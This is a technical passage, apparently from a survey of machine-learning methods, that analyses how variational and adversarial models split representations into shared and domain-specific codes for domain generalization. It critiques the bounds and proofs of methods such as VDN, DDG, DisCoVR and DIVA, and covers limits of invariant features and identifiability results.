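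Suppose digits are either upright or at 45°, equally often, and the shared code is a single number. The encoder gives every upright digit the value 0, and gives each digit at 45° the value −1 or 1, equally often. The best logistic regression on this number gives each angle a probability of one half, because any slope that helps with the digits coded 1 hurts at least as much with those coded −1. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69, which equals H(d), so the estimated leakage is zero. A classifier that squares the code first would identify the angle every time, so the true leakage is 0.69, the maximum.

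The slope of this logistic regression is zero, so moving a code does not change the prediction, and the reversed gradient that trains the encoder is zero. More generally, minimizing a lower bound on leakage does not necessarily reduce leakage. To force leakage down, the training loss would have to be an upper bound on it.

A more flexible classifier misses less domain information, but it can still miss some. With the VFAE, for instance, a random forest could predict age from the codes when a linear classifier could not. The same limit applies to a new classifier trained on the codes after the model is finished. If it can predict the domain, there is leakage, but its failure to do so doesn't rule out leakage that it cannot detect.

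### The Conditional Subspace VAE

Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, put such a classifier inside a VAE. Their aim was to edit images, for example by adding glasses to a photograph of a face, and not to transfer a classifier to new domains. The attribute label, such as glasses or no glasses, plays the part of d. The model assumes that z does not depend on d, that w does, and that the decoder reads both. It minimises the negative ELBO

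$$M_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x\mid z,w) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\mid x,d)\,\|\,p(w\mid d)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \log p(d)\big].$$

Klys and colleagues point out that the formula assumes that z and d are independent, but that minimising it does not make them so. The VFAE had the same weakness, and Klys and colleagues likewise add a second term, with its own weight:

$$M_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{d} g(d\mid z)\,\log g(d\mid z)\Big].$$

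This loss is the negative entropy of the classifier's predictions, so minimising it trains the encoder to produce codes for which those predictions are close to uniform. The classifier is trained separately to raise the probability it assigns to the true label.

Reversing the gradient of the classifier's loss instead lets the encoder succeed by making the classifier confidently wrong. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6, far above the 0.69 of a classifier that gives both labels equal probability. But swapping its two answers would then identify the label almost perfectly. The entropy of those predictions is only 0.06, against a maximum of 0.69, so the entropy term does not reward this outcome. The entropy term still does not repair the lower bound, because a weak classifier also gives the two labels near-equal probabilities when the code leaks the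 label.

Klys and colleagues also guard against an uninformative shared code by making w small. Each attribute gets two numbers, too few to reconstruct a face, so the decoder has to use z for most of the image. Two numbers still carry more information than the label alone, since different points in this space produce different styles of glasses, whereas a decoder that receives only the label has to treat all glasses alike.

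The Conditional Subspace VAE of Klys and colleagues reconstructs the image from both z and the domain code w, through the decoder p(x|z, w). Its objective therefore does not support the criticism by Slavutsky and colleagues that it reconstructs from w alone, which would leave z unused. Their milder criticism elsewhere in the paper does hold, because with a single joint reconstruction, a large enough w could carry the whole image and leave z uninformative. Limiting w to two dimensions prevents this for faces, but not for data with only two or three dimensions.

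### Recombining codes: the Variational Disentanglement Network

A split can also be tested by decoding the shared code of one image with the domain code of another. Combining the shared code of a 7 rotated 15° with the domain code of a 3 rotated 60° should give a 7 rotated 60°. In *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) made this test part of training their Variational Disentanglement Network (VDN).

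VDN starts from an assumption. Wang and colleagues suppose that an ideal encoder exists whose codes have the same distribution for each class in every domain, the unseen one included, and always determine the label. Write P(z|x) for the ideal encoder's output and Q(z|x) for that of the trained one. The distance between them cannot be computed, so they derive an upper bound on it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid x)\,\|\,P(z\mid x)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid x)\,\|\,P(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q,\;w\sim P(w)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,w)\big] + C .$$

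Here C does not depend on the encoder. The proof rearranges the ELBO identity and then introduces the domain code w. The inequality follows because p(x|z) is an average of p(x|z, w) over domain codes, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

The bound averages over w drawn from a prior, whereas an ordinary VAE draws w from an encoder that takes the image as input. This makes the bound very loose. Suppose there are five equally common angles, and the decoder gives the image a log-probability of 0 if w holds the right angle and −100 if it holds a wrong one. Then −log p(x|z) is about 1.6, but the bound replaces it with the average negative log-probability over random angles, which is 80.

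Taken literally, the bound would also make the domain code useless. If w is drawn at random, it is unrelated to x, so the decoder that minimises the expected loss ignores w.

The actual training procedure avoids this by departing from the formula. For each batch, VDN

1. encodes every image into z and w;
2. shuffles the domain codes, so that each z meets the w of another image;
3. decodes both the original and the shuffled pairs;
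4. compares the images from the original pairs with their inputs, using the features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels;
5. passes the images from the shuffled pairs to a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

The discriminator is necessary because the data contain no true image for a shuffled pair, such as the same handwritten 7 in the other image's style. It has a separate output for each domain, so it can reject a realistic image from the wrong domain. Its score replaces the missing probability p(x|z, w), but the score is not itself a probability, so the quantity that VDN minimises is no longer the upper bound. The label predictor also trains on the recombined images, each with the label of the image that supplied z.

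Recombination catches some leakage of domain information into z. If z encodes the 15° angle and the decoder uses it, the 7 comes out at the wrong angle for the 60° domain and the discriminator can reject it. However, the decoder can learn to take the angle from w and ignore the one in z. The recombined images then look right, but z still encodes the 15° angle and a label predictor trained on z can use it.

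The first term of the bound, KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z)), should remove such unused information, because it makes every stored detail costly. Wang and colleagues found that optimising it directly hurt accuracy, as their z is a large block of features from the middle of the classifier. They replaced it with KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z)), which compares the prior with the distribution of codes pooled over all images. The two quantities differ by exactly the information that the code holds about the image:

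$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(z\mid x)\,\|\,P(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z)\,\|\,P(z)\big).$$

For example, suppose that each image has a code with variance 0.01, and that the centres of these codes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.99. The pooled codes then match the prior N(0, 1) exactly, so the replacement term is zero, while the original term averages 2.3 per coordinate. Wang and colleagues relate the two terms by an inequality with a constant M, the largest factor by which knowing the code can raise the probability of an image. They do not estimate M. For a training set of 10,000 equally likely images that a code can identify exactly, M is 10,000 and the inequality adds a constant of about 92,000, so a small replacement term guarantees little about the original.

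The replacement does discourage leakage, but the reason appears only in the description of the network. A second discriminator receives each code with its domain label and compares the codes with samples from the prior. To fool it, the codes of every domain must follow the same prior, which makes the domains look alike. This part of VDN therefore works much like DANN, and a weak discriminator would underestimate leakage here too.

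Wang and colleagues' second theorem extends the argument to the unseen domain. It bounds the encoder's error on a target image by a weighted sum of its errors on source images that share the same ideal code. The weights $b_i$ must be large enough that, at every z, the density of the target image's code is at most the weighted sum of the source densities. Wang and colleagues consider this a mild condition that normal distributions meet because they are positive everywhere, but positivity is not sufficient. Suppose the codes are normally distributed single numbers with equal variances, and the target code has a larger mean than every source code. As z increases, the ratio of the target density to each source density grows without limit, so no finite weights work. The theorem therefore gives no bound in the case that matters for domain generalization, where a new domain pushes the codes outside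 the range seen in training.

### Setting a constraint instead of a weight

All of these losses need weights, and poorly chosen weights can undo the separation. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets a tolerance instead, and the weight is learned during training. Its method, DDG, needs no domain labels. One encoder produces a semantic code z, from which the model predicts the label. Another produces a variation code w, which should hold all other variation, both within and between domains. The variation code therefore combines the roles of DIVA's domain and residual codes.

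DDG minimises the label loss subject to a constraint for almost every pair of images x and x′:

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\; D(z(x),\,w(x'))\big) \le m .$$

D is the decoder, dist is the average or total pixel difference, depending on the implementation, and m is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. To solve the problem, DDG multiplies the average excess over m by a weight λ, adds it to the label loss, and alternates between two steps. The first trains the networks with λ fixed. The second changes λ by a step size η times the excess, keeping λ at or above zero.

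If m is 0.3, η is 0.1 and the average distance is 0.5, λ rises by 0.02. If the distance later drops to 0.2, λ falls by 0.01 and the label loss regains influence. The tolerance is easier to interpret than a weight because it has the same units as the pixels.

Unlike this rule, the detailed algorithm of Zhang and colleagues replaces every negative excess with zero before updating λ. λ therefore stays the same when the distance drops to 0.2, and it can never decrease during training. Its final value depends on η and the length of training, so the researcher still has to tune the balance, though less directly.

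A bigger problem is that the constraint requires the image decoded from the semantic code of x and the variation code of x′ to be close to x. If x is a 7 at 15° and x′ is a 3 at 60°, a good split should produce a 7 at 60°, but the constraint favours a 7 at 15°. A decoder that ignores the variation code w can satisfy the constraint even with a tolerance of zero if the semantic code stores the complete image, including its angle. The variation code is then uninformative, and leakage in the semantic code is maximal.

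The published images do not show this failure. Swapping the codes of two dog photographs, for example, changes the colour of the coat and leaves the dog recognisable. But Zhang and colleagues added a discriminator and a cycle loss to make those images, although they present the method as free of adversarial training. The cycle loss swaps the variation codes of two images, decodes them, encodes the results, swaps the codes back and requires the original images to return. It lets the intermediate 7 appear at 60°. A decoder that ignores w also satisfies the cycle loss, so the design of the decoder probably matters too. In these experiments, the decoder builds the picture from the variation code and uses the semantic code only to adjust its layers, which makes the variation code hard to ignore.

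Zhang and colleagues support DDG with a theorem about the gap between the constrained problem and the version solved with a finite network on finite data. The gap shrinks as the networks become more flexible and the sample grows. The theorem concerns how well training solves the stated problem, but a solution to that problem may not separate the factors at all.

### DisCoVR: two reconstructions and a game

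DisCoVR, the method of Slavutsky and colleagues, combines an adversarial classifier with two further devices against an uninformative code. It uses domain labels but no class labels. The generative model draws z from a standard normal prior and w from a prior that depends on d, and produces the image from both. The shared encoder reads only the image, so it can process images from a new domain. The domain encoder reads the image and d. The objective is

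$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,w)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log g(d\mid z)\big] - \alpha_1\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \alpha_2\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\mid x,d)\,\|\,p(w\mid d)\big).$$

The encoders and decoders maximise this quantity and the domain classifier g minimises it, so training is a *max–min game*. For a given shared encoder, the optimal classifier outputs the true p(d|z), and the classifier term then equals H(d|z). The encoder raises this term by removing information about the domain from z, up to a maximum of H(d), which it reaches when z and d are independent.

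The two reconstructions come from separate decoders. One receives only z, so the loss is large if z is empty. If z held no information about the domain, this decoder could at best produce a compromise between domains. In a test on photographs of faces with and without glasses, the images decoded from z alone all had faint "pseudo-glasses", whether or not the person wore any.

The same term also encourages leakage, because the decoder that reads only z can learn the angle only from z. Suppose that knowing which of five angles applies raises the log-probability of an image by 50. Hiding the angle can raise the classifier term by at most ln 5, or 1.61, so that term would need about 31 times the weight of this reconstruction before hiding the angle improved the objective. The objective above shows weights only on the KL terms, but Slavutsky and colleagues also weight the other terms in their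 experiments. On one synthetic data set, they gave the classifier term 80 times the weight of the reconstruction from z. In their ablation, the domain code held no domain information until the classifier's weight was well above zero.

The classifier reads the image decoded from z rather than z itself, and in most experiments it is only a logistic regression. Slavutsky and colleagues found that this made training more stable, while a classifier on z gave similar results after much more tuning. But the decoded image can contain no more domain information than z, so the lower bound becomes weaker. The decoder also trains on the same objective as the encoder, so it can learn to leave domain information out of the image while z retains it. Slavutsky and colleagues argue that maximising the lower bound also maximises the mutual information. That may be true when training the classifier, but the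 encoder has to minimise the mutual information, and minimising a lower bound does not guarantee this.

DisCoVR's other device is the prior for the domain code. It is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the average shared code of the domain:

$$p(w\mid d=k) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, I), \qquad \mu_k = \text{average of } z \text{ over the images of domain } k .$$

If the upright digits have an average shared code z of 0.3 and those at 45° an average of −0.1, the priors for w in the two domains are centred at 0.3 and −0.1. This link should keep z informative, because a useful z also gives w a better prior. The two codes of a single image stay separate because w depends on z only through its average over the domain.

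Slavutsky and colleagues note that if z becomes invariant, as intended, it has the same average in every domain, so all the priors for w coincide. The KL penalty on z also pulls this shared average towards zero, so the prior for w approaches N(0, I), which made w a redundant copy of z in another of their ablations. The benefit of the domain averages must therefore arise before z is fully invariant, perhaps by steering early training towards a good solution. DIVA's learned priors can remain distinct however invariant the class code becomes.

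### Testing the criticism of DIVA

Slavutsky and colleagues object that DIVA makes z and w independent, although they are dependent once the image is known. The leaning 1 from the previous section shows this dependence.

However, this does not distinguish the two models. *DIVA* describes its codes as "marginally independent by construction", meaning independent before the image x is known. DisCoVR's generative model has the same property because it multiplies p(z) by a distribution of w that does not involve z. Both generative models also permit dependence once x is known. DIVA's separate encoders do not capture that dependence, and neither do DisCoVR's, which use the product of q(z|x) and q(w|x, d).

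Slavutsky and colleagues show that this simplification lowers the ELBO by the average KL divergence from q(z|x) to the exact distribution of z given x, w and d. They describe this loss as the result of making the shared code depend only on the image. DisCoVR does benefit from giving d to the domain encoder. If a leaning 1 comes from the 15° domain, w can record that angle directly from d, but the shared encoder must still infer from the image how much of the slant is due to handwriting.

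They also object, correctly, that DIVA has no adversarial term and can therefore leak. But the version they criticise has only two codes, one for the domain and one for everything else. It omits DIVA's class code, along with that code's prior and classifier, because their data have no class labels. Leakage in their z therefore corresponds to leakage in DIVA's residual code, which the label predictor does not use.

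### The uniqueness proof

Slavutsky and colleagues also prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium, a point at which neither the classifier nor the encoders can do better by changing. The proof assumes that the set of distributions available to each encoder is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. DisCoVR uses normal distributions, which do not form a convex set. For example, an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) has two peaks, so it is not normal.

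The proof has a gap even for convex sets. It shows that the objective is strictly concave in the shared encoder while the domain encoder is fixed, and strictly concave in the domain encoder while the shared encoder is fixed. This does not make it concave in both together. The function

$$f(a,b) = -a^2 - b^2 + 4ab$$

is strictly concave in a for every fixed b, and in b for every fixed a. On the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, it nevertheless has two maxima, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both with the value 2. The product 4ab causes this. DisCoVR's objective contains a similar product, the average of log p(z, w|x, d) over the outputs of both encoders. The proof therefore does not exclude several equilibria, and training runs with different random starting weights could settle on different splits of the same data.

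## Where invariant features alone fall short

Even when the separation losses give the shared code z exactly the same distribution in every domain, and a label predictor that uses z makes no errors on the source, its error on the target can still be high. This matters for split models because most of their label predictors use only the shared code.

### A perfect match with the labels reversed

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input x is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain.

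Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so neither a domain classifier nor MMD can find a difference. But source points have label 1 above z = 1/2, and target points have label 1 below it. Whatever a classifier outputs for a given z is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier

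$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are its source and target error rates. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target point.

In the bound that motivates DANN, this encoder reduces the domain distance to 0 but raises β from 0 to 1. β is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can reach. Measuring this increase requires target labels, which are unavailable during training.

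An encoder that instead maps each target input to 2 − x solves the problem. The target points again fill the interval evenly, but label 1 now lies above 1/2 in both domains. Both encoders allow zero source error and match the domains perfectly, so DANN's objective has the same value for each.

Adding a domain code does not help either. Let w record whether x came from the source or the target. With either encoder, a decoder can recover x exactly from z and w, and the two codes share no information. The label, reconstruction and separation losses are therefore equally low for the good encoder and the bad one, so training can still select the bad one. Labels from a second domain would make it possible to detect the bad encoder, because its errors across the two domains add up to 1. Domain generalization has such labels for its training domains, but not for the unseen one.

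### Classes that are more common in one domain

Half the inputs in each domain of that example have label 1. Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit for two-class problems in which the class frequencies differ. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence, in base-2 logarithms, from each of two distributions to their midpoint. Its square root, the JS distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the distance between the label distributions is at least as large as the distance between the feature distributions,

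$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose that 50% of the source scans and 90% of the target scans show a disease. The midpoint is 70%, and the KL divergences of the source and target label distributions from it are 0.126 and 0.168 bits. Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.147 bits. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the source and target error rates must add up to at least half of 0.147, or about 7%.

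The actual error is much higher than the bound. When the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts the disease equally often in both. Its error in each domain is at least the gap between the predicted rate and the true rate, so the two errors add up to at least 40%. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore misclassifies at least 40% of the target scans. The bound is even looser in the earlier example, where it equals 0 while the errors sum to 1, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

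They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur at different rates. In all four pairings, target accuracy peaked early and then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising. The decline is consistent with the bound, but matching classes to the wrong labels would also cause it.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant representations with a low source error "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". The problem grows with the difference. If one of two classes makes up 50% of the source data and 90% of the target data, the error rates of a classifier on perfectly invariant features must add up to at least 40% across the two domains. If the shares are 50% and 55%, that minimum is only 5%.

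Zhao and colleagues extend their bound to methods with a separate encoder for each domain, and cite Domain Separation Networks as an example. But that model has one shared encoder, so the original bound already covers it. DIVA is less affected when class proportions differ between domains, because a domain with more diseased scans can have more class codes near the "diseased" prior. Adding the VFAE's MMD penalty to the class code would bring back the conflict between invariance and differing class proportions.

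### Content whose frequency changes

The features that define a class can be more common in some domains than in others. *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2022) calls this *latent covariate shift*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that an image comes from a hidden content variable $z_c$, which determines the label, and a hidden style variable, which does not. The distribution of content, $p(z_c|d)$, changes between domains, but the rule that connects content to the label, $p(y|z_c)$, stays the same. In ordinary covariate shift, the stable rule connects the whole image to the label.

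Their example is animal fur, whose colour and texture vary by region but still help identify the animal. Suppose that in both the north and the south, a white animal is an Arctic fox with probability 0.9 and a brown one with probability 0.1. In the north 80% of the animals are white, and in the south 20% are. A classifier that predicts from fur colour is then wrong 10% of the time in both regions.

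If a code computed from fur colour must have the same distribution in both regions, it cannot depend on fur colour at all. If it takes some value with probability a for white animals and b for brown ones, that value has frequency 0.8a + 0.2b in the north and 0.2a + 0.8b in the south, and these are equal only if a = b. The classifier can then do no better than give every animal the same label. If it labels them all "Arctic fox", it is wrong for 26% of the northern animals and 74% of the southern ones.

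The word "invariant" has two meanings. DANN and MMD are used to learn a code whose distribution p(z) is the same in every domain. Liu and colleagues look for one whose relation to the label, p(y|z), is the same. Fur colour has the same relation to the label in every domain, but its distribution varies.

A split model with a DANN-style loss moves fur colour into the domain code. The decoder can still use it there, but a label predictor that uses only the shared code cannot, so the split does not improve predictions. Liu and colleagues instead separate content from style, allow both to vary by domain, and predict the label from the content. This works only if the data are sufficient to determine which hidden variables are content, a condition that the recovery theorems address.

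### Invariance over more and more domains

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that the loss of useful features grows with the number of training domains. They use a milder requirement, that the code has the same distribution across domains within each class, which removes the conflict with class frequencies. Their objective is

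$$\max\; I(z;y) - \lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(z;d \mid y,\, d\in\{i,j\}\big).$$

Each pair of domains adds a nonnegative penalty, so adding domains can never raise the best achievable value of the objective. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that if exact invariance is achievable at the optimum for every set of domains, the label information I(z;y) in the best code cannot rise as the set grows.

The reasoning holds as long as I(z;y) is measured on the same data before and after, but pooling in a new domain changes the data. If the first domain contains only 7s, I(z;y) is zero there, and adding a domain of 1s raises it. The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss, which may be zero, and doesn't cover accuracy on unseen domains, where dropping a misleading feature helps.

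Their experiment is more informative. They raised the number of training domains on rotated and coloured digits while keeping the total number of training images fixed. They tested CORAL, an invariant-feature method that matches the means and covariances of the features. Its accuracy on a held-out domain peaked and then fell, by 2.6 points with the weakest penalty and by 7.9 points with the strongest. Some of the decline may come from having fewer images per domain, but the larger drop under a stronger penalty suggests that the penalty also contributes.

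MESSI, an alternative to aligning features across all domains, has six small networks called experts. A router decides how much each expert contributes to each image, and an expert aligns a class across two domains only if it handles that class in both. On PACS, the same architecture scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all domains and 90.9% as the full MESSI model. Without the two loss terms that make the routing decisive and balanced, MESSI scored only 89.0%. Selective alignment alone therefore avoided the drop caused by global alignment but did no better than using no alignment.

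### The case for predicting from the domain code

Splitting a representation into one shared code and one domain code leaves no natural place for a factor that only some domains share. In PACS, photographs and paintings have informative backgrounds, while cartoons and sketches mostly have white ones. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, argue that a classifier should use such features. If a model learns to tell dogs from fish using photographs and sketches, an invariant code keeps the animal's outline and drops the house or ocean behind it, even though the background would help classify a new photograph.

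Their theorem compares the label information in an image $x_1$ from one source domain with that in $z_I$, a code that keeps only what the image shares with an image $x_2$ from another:

$$I(x_1;y) = I(z_I;y) + \epsilon_1, \qquad \epsilon_1 = I(x_1;y\mid x_2) > 0 .$$

The theorem assumes that $\epsilon_1$, the information about the label that the photograph adds once the sketch is known, is positive. If the sketch already determines the label, as it does for a clearly drawn dog, $\epsilon_1$ is zero and the advantage disappears. Every quantity in the theorem also refers to source domains, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a new domain.

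Their model, mDSDI, has no decoder. It trains two encoders with five losses or procedures:

- an adversarial domain classifier removes domain information from the invariant code;
- an ordinary domain classifier makes the domain code predict d;
- a penalty pushes the covariance between the two codes towards zero;
- a label predictor reads both codes, during training and at test time;
- a *meta-training* step holds out one source domain at a time, updates the domain encoder and label predictor on the others, and adjusts them so that the update also lowers the error on the held-out domain.

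The last step favours domain features that were useful in a domain left out of the preceding training step, which is the closest available imitation of a new domain. The supplement to *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* overstates the strength of the covariance penalty by treating zero covariance as independence. In the earlier example, a code and its square have zero covariance but are still dependent.

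### When the link to the label reverses

The same supplement describes how the method can fail. A model that has learned to associate camels with deserts will do worse on a camel in a field. In a test on digits with coloured backgrounds, Bui and colleagues gave the digit 1 in the target domain the yellow background that the digit 2 had in a source domain, and accuracy on the 1s dropped by 40%. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since camels do live mostly in deserts.

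Colored MNIST is a standard test in which the relationship between colour and label reverses between training and testing. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training domains, but for only 10% in the test domain. Bui and colleagues tested 15 methods, including DANN, MMD and mDSDI, and all scored about 10% in the test domain.

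The invariant-feature methods failed for a simple reason. About half the images in every domain are red, so the distribution of colour is the same everywhere and matching p(z) gives the encoder no reason to drop it. A separation loss that only removes domain information would leave colour in the shared code as well. Whether such a loss puts a feature in the right place depends on both meanings of "invariant":

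| Feature | Same distribution in every domain? | Same relation to the label? | Code that a loss on domain information favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit shape | Yes | Yes | Shared, where it is useful |
| Colour in Colored MNIST | Yes | No | Shared, where it misleads |
| Fur colour under latent covariate shift | No | Yes | Domain, where most label predictors cannot use it |
| Background in animal photographs | No | No | Domain, where it does no harm unless the predictor reads it |

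The strongest formal defence of invariance uses the second meaning. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) assumes that some subset of the input variables has the same relation to y in every training domain and in the target. It proves that predicting from this subset alone minimises the worst-case squared error over all targets that preserve the relation. If a predictor relies on other variables, that reliance increases its error in at least one such target. The result depends on the assumption about the target, which cannot be tested on the training data. The theorem also starts from known variables, whereas an image model has to learn its features.

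*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the causal graph under which the full set of stable features is the most robust choice. It also gives a counterexample in which the condition fails and the full set is not the most robust.

Worst-case reasoning may be too cautious if reversals are rare. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore also compare average errors in a linear model with one extra variable whose link to y varies randomly between domains. If the link averages zero, ignoring the variable is always better on average than pooling the training data. If the link has a consistent direction, pooling is worse only when the link varies enough.

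In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images on average, but for only 10% in a domain where the correlation is reversed. If a fraction r of new domains are reversed, relying on colour gives an average accuracy of 0.85 − 0.75r, which beats the 75% from shape only if r is below about 13%. But when r is 13%, there is about a three-in-four chance that neither of two training domains is reversed, so their data could not show whether relying on colour is safe.

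Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, relax the requirement of invariance without fully trusting features that vary between domains. In their example, panels of people answer moral questions. Who chooses to answer a question differs between panels, but people with the same values answer it the same way in any panel. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that only this last relation is stable, generate target distributions consistent with the source data, and train against the worst of them. On the reversed Colored MNIST domain, their method reached 76% accuracy, while plain training and five other methods stayed around 10%. Shape alone allows roughly 76%, so the method avoided the misleading colour but did not exploit it.

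### Information about the target

A domain code computed from an image contains no information beyond what is in the image. A label predictor that takes both this code and the domain-invariant code as input is therefore still a function of the image, and a flexible enough classifier trained in the ordinary way could represent the same function.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out when information about the domain, such as a description of it, must help. Let γ be the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, and let ε be the probability that two possible descriptions for the same input have different most likely labels. A classifier that uses the description can lower the error by at least γε/2, which is 6 percentage points when γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.3. If one classifier is best in every domain, the gain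 is zero, and Zhu and colleagues attribute improvements such as those of Bui and colleagues to models too limited to reach that classifier.

Their experiments fit this account. On PACS, adding a short text such as "a pencil sketch" raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small pretrained image model, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one from the same family. On sentences whose sentiment annotators often disagreed about, adding the annotator's profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. On product reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised it by about one point.

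Unlabelled target data can also supply this information. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) criticises mDSDI for using unstable features in the target exactly as it did in training, and shows how to relearn their meaning instead. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains a classifier on stable features, meaning those with the same p(y|z) in every domain. In the target domain, this classifier assigns each example a random *pseudo-label* according to its predicted probabilities. A second classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features, and a correction allows for the errors they contain:

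$$\Pr[y=1\mid w] = \frac{\Pr[\hat y=1\mid w] + a_0 + a_1 - 1 - a_1}{a_0+a_1-1} = \frac{\Pr[\hat y=1\mid w] + a_0 - 1}{a_0+a_1-1}.$$

Here $w$ stands for the unstable features, $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. The method estimates these accuracies from the stable classifier's probabilities.

Suppose the classes are equally common and the stable feature is right 75% of the time. The pseudo-labels are then right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for each class. If 40% of the examples whose unstable feature points to class 1 receive that pseudo-label, the corrected probability of class 1 is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10. The unstable feature is therefore wrong for nine in ten of these examples, and the model can treat it as evidence for the other class.

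On synthetic data with these properties, plain training scored 9.9% in the target domain. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every domain, scored 74.9%. Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2%, close to the 90% maximum. The proof requires the stable features to be better than chance in the target, and the two kinds of feature to be independent within each class. Stable Feature Boosting still scored 88.6% in a second synthetic test that broke the independence condition.

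Splitting the representation can therefore repair one failure of a single invariant representation. The split keeps the domain-dependent features that an invariant representation discards, so a model can relearn how they relate to the label when unlabelled target data become available. DIVA and Domain Separation Networks do not do this relearning. It also requires a batch of target examples, because a single image from an unseen domain gives the model no evidence about whether the link between those features and the label has reversed.

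## When theory guarantees that the split can be recovered

Liu and colleagues propose predicting from content while ignoring style, which works only if the data determine which hidden variables are content. A split is *identifiable* when every model that fits the data perfectly produces the same codes, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Images without labels or further assumptions are not enough to make a split identifiable.

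### Rotated codes fit the data equally well

Suppose that two independent hidden numbers, the stroke thickness a and the slant b, generate the images of a digit, and that each follows N(0, 1). A well-separated model has one code for each. Now rotate the pair by 45° and use these codes instead:

$$a' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new codes are also independent, and each follows N(0, 1). A decoder that first computes a and b from a′ and b′ and then draws as before produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the images are not enough to tell which model is true. Yet both new codes mix the two factors, since raising the thickness by 1 raises each code by 0.71.

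*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extends this argument to any model with two or more independent continuous hidden variables. The proof replaces each variable by its percentile, converts the percentiles into independent N(0, 1) numbers, multiplies these by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and then reverses the two conversions. The matrix rotates or reflects the numbers, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Infinitely many such matrices exist, so every separated model has infinitely many alternatives that generate the same data but in which every code depends on every true factor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

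The theorem covers arbitrary models, but a particular training method may still favour one of the rivals. An ordinary VAE encoder, for example, outputs a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, so it cannot represent correlated errors. If an image shows the thickness precisely and the slant only roughly, the errors in a′ and b′ are correlated, and the rotated model therefore has a lower ELBO. If the image shows both equally well, the errors are uncorrelated and neither model is favoured.

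Locatello and colleagues also looked for such preferences in practice by training more than 12,000 models. They used six VAE variants on seven data sets, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. The random start and the penalty strength affected separation more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that separated codes reduce the number of labelled examples a later task needs.

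### What domain and class labels add

In *DIVA*, Ilse and colleagues argue that the impossibility result does not apply to their model because they train it on domain and class labels and its three codes are independent of one another.

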